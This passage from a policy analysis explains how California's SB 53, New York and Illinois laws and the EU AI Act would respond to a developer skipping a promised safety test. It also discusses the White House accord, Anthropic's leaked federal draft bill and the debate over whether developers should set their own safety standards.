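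The attorney general would first have to find out that the company had not run the test, and the company's quarterly summary might not mention it. A biologist on the testing team could report the omission, and SB 53 would protect them from retaliation. An engineer who only used the model might have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, because SB 53's protections cover only staff responsible for handling safety risks.

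New York could seek the same amount for a first violation and up to $3 million for a repeat violation. Its new office could also require developers to report when they completed each promised test, which would make a two-month gap easy to see.

In **Illinois**, the auditor should notice the gap by comparing the test date with the date staff got the model. The report would have to explain the lapse, and the public could read about it, subject to redactions. That embarrassment would probably hurt a company of this size more than the fine. But the auditor might find nothing if the company had promised only "appropriate testing at appropriate times" in its framework.

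The **European Commission** could impose by far the largest penalty, up to $1.5 billion for this company. It would have to show that the developer had breached the AI Act, and it could use the broken framework as evidence. It might struggle to show a breach for the two months of internal use, because the Act mainly covers models on the European market. Its case would be stronger if the company had also released the model untested.

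The developer could have avoided most of this by changing its framework in February. SB 53 gives developers 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it, and does not require advance notice. A company could drop a test, deploy the model, and tell the public a few weeks later. Anthropic's voluntary policy is stricter on this point because it requires the company to publish a new version by the day it takes effect.

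### What regulators have enforced so far

New York's law does not take effect until January 2027, and Illinois's auditors do not start until a year later. California's attorney general has been able to sue since January 2026 and the Commission has been able to fine since August, but neither is known to have penalised a developer for breaking its safety framework.

This does not show that developers have kept their promises. The reports that California receives are confidential, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish even an anonymised summary of incidents until January 2027. An investigation could be under way without outsiders knowing. For now, the effect of SB 53 is easiest to see in the frameworks that xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote or rewrote because of it.

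In the Carnegie Endowment's November study of SB 53, Ziosi and her co-authors treat this as an early stage. They explain that California still has to decide which companies the law should cover, how much detail a framework needs and how to sort through incident reports. The level of detail matters most for enforcement, since a vague framework is nearly impossible to violate. They also urge the state to build its capacity to evaluate models and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

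People who understand these laws often end up working for AI developers or for the state. One of the study's authors has since joined Anthropic, another the Office of Emergency Services, and a member of its advisory group is now at OpenAI. They did the work before they moved, but a state office that has to question Anthropic's experts will be competing with Anthropic to hire people with the same expertise.

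### Washington's plans and the fate of the state laws

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for use in the absence of a comprehensive federal law, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress replaced the state laws in 2027, Illinois's audit requirement could end before the first audit took place.

Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Legally it is no stronger than the Seoul pledges, and it lacks a deadline like the one that made those pledges effective.

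Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill, which leaked. thezvi describes it as a variation on another proposal, the Frontier Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. thezvi does not consider it clearly better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law. Calvin objected that it seemed designed to stop states from blocking dangerous models, and that it set an enormously high bar for the federal government to block one. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, and said the company had argued for a stronger SB 53 than California passed.

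Amodei's later proposals are tougher than the draft as Calvin describes it. In the second part of "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 30 November, he set out five principles for federal legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the frontier. Mathur reports that companies would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the model, and regulators could block its training, internal use or release if they judged the risk unacceptable.

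This would fill the largest gap in SB 53, which lets California punish a developer for breaking its commitments but not stop a dangerous training run that the developer never promised to avoid. Amodei also wants the law to forbid training or releasing a model that has crossed a specified threshold without matching improvements in safety. That only helps if someone other than the developer sets the threshold or at least has to approve it. These are still only principles, so a final bill could defer to companies as much as the leaked draft does.

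### Should developers keep setting the standards?

The case for leaving standards to developers is that they have the models, the test results and most of the specialists, and that the subject changes quickly. If California had written Anthropic's 2023 thresholds into law, companies might still have to apply safeguards at a level of self-replication that Anthropic has since concluded does not need them. Amending a statute usually takes far longer than the five months in which Anthropic published five versions of its policy. Ziosi calls this an evidence dilemma, because rules that come too early may lock in bad methods and rules that come too late leave people exposed.

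A disclosure law is a sensible response to that dilemma if legislators use what they learn. California's Department of Technology has to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027. It doesn't have to recommend any for thresholds or safeguards, where developers differ most.

The argument against this approach is that companies choose the rules they can be punished for breaking. Under SB 53, a developer that promises to run a particular test within a particular time can be fined for conduct that would be lawful for a rival that promised only to test "as appropriate". Audits do not solve this, because an auditor can only compare a company's conduct with its own written commitments.

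Mathur reports a related argument from inside the industry. Amodei thinks voluntary commitments cannot be enough because one careless company can endanger the public even if all the others behave well. Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its duty to pause. This is a strong argument for common minimum standards, though such standards would also favour a company that already meets most of them.

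Legislators could set rules for developers' frameworks without writing every test themselves. They could copy the European requirement that thresholds be measurable and that at least one be beyond what the current model has reached. They could also require developers to give notice before weakening their frameworks. Either change would make promises harder to weaken, although a government would still need its own experts to judge whether a measurable threshold was set in the right place.
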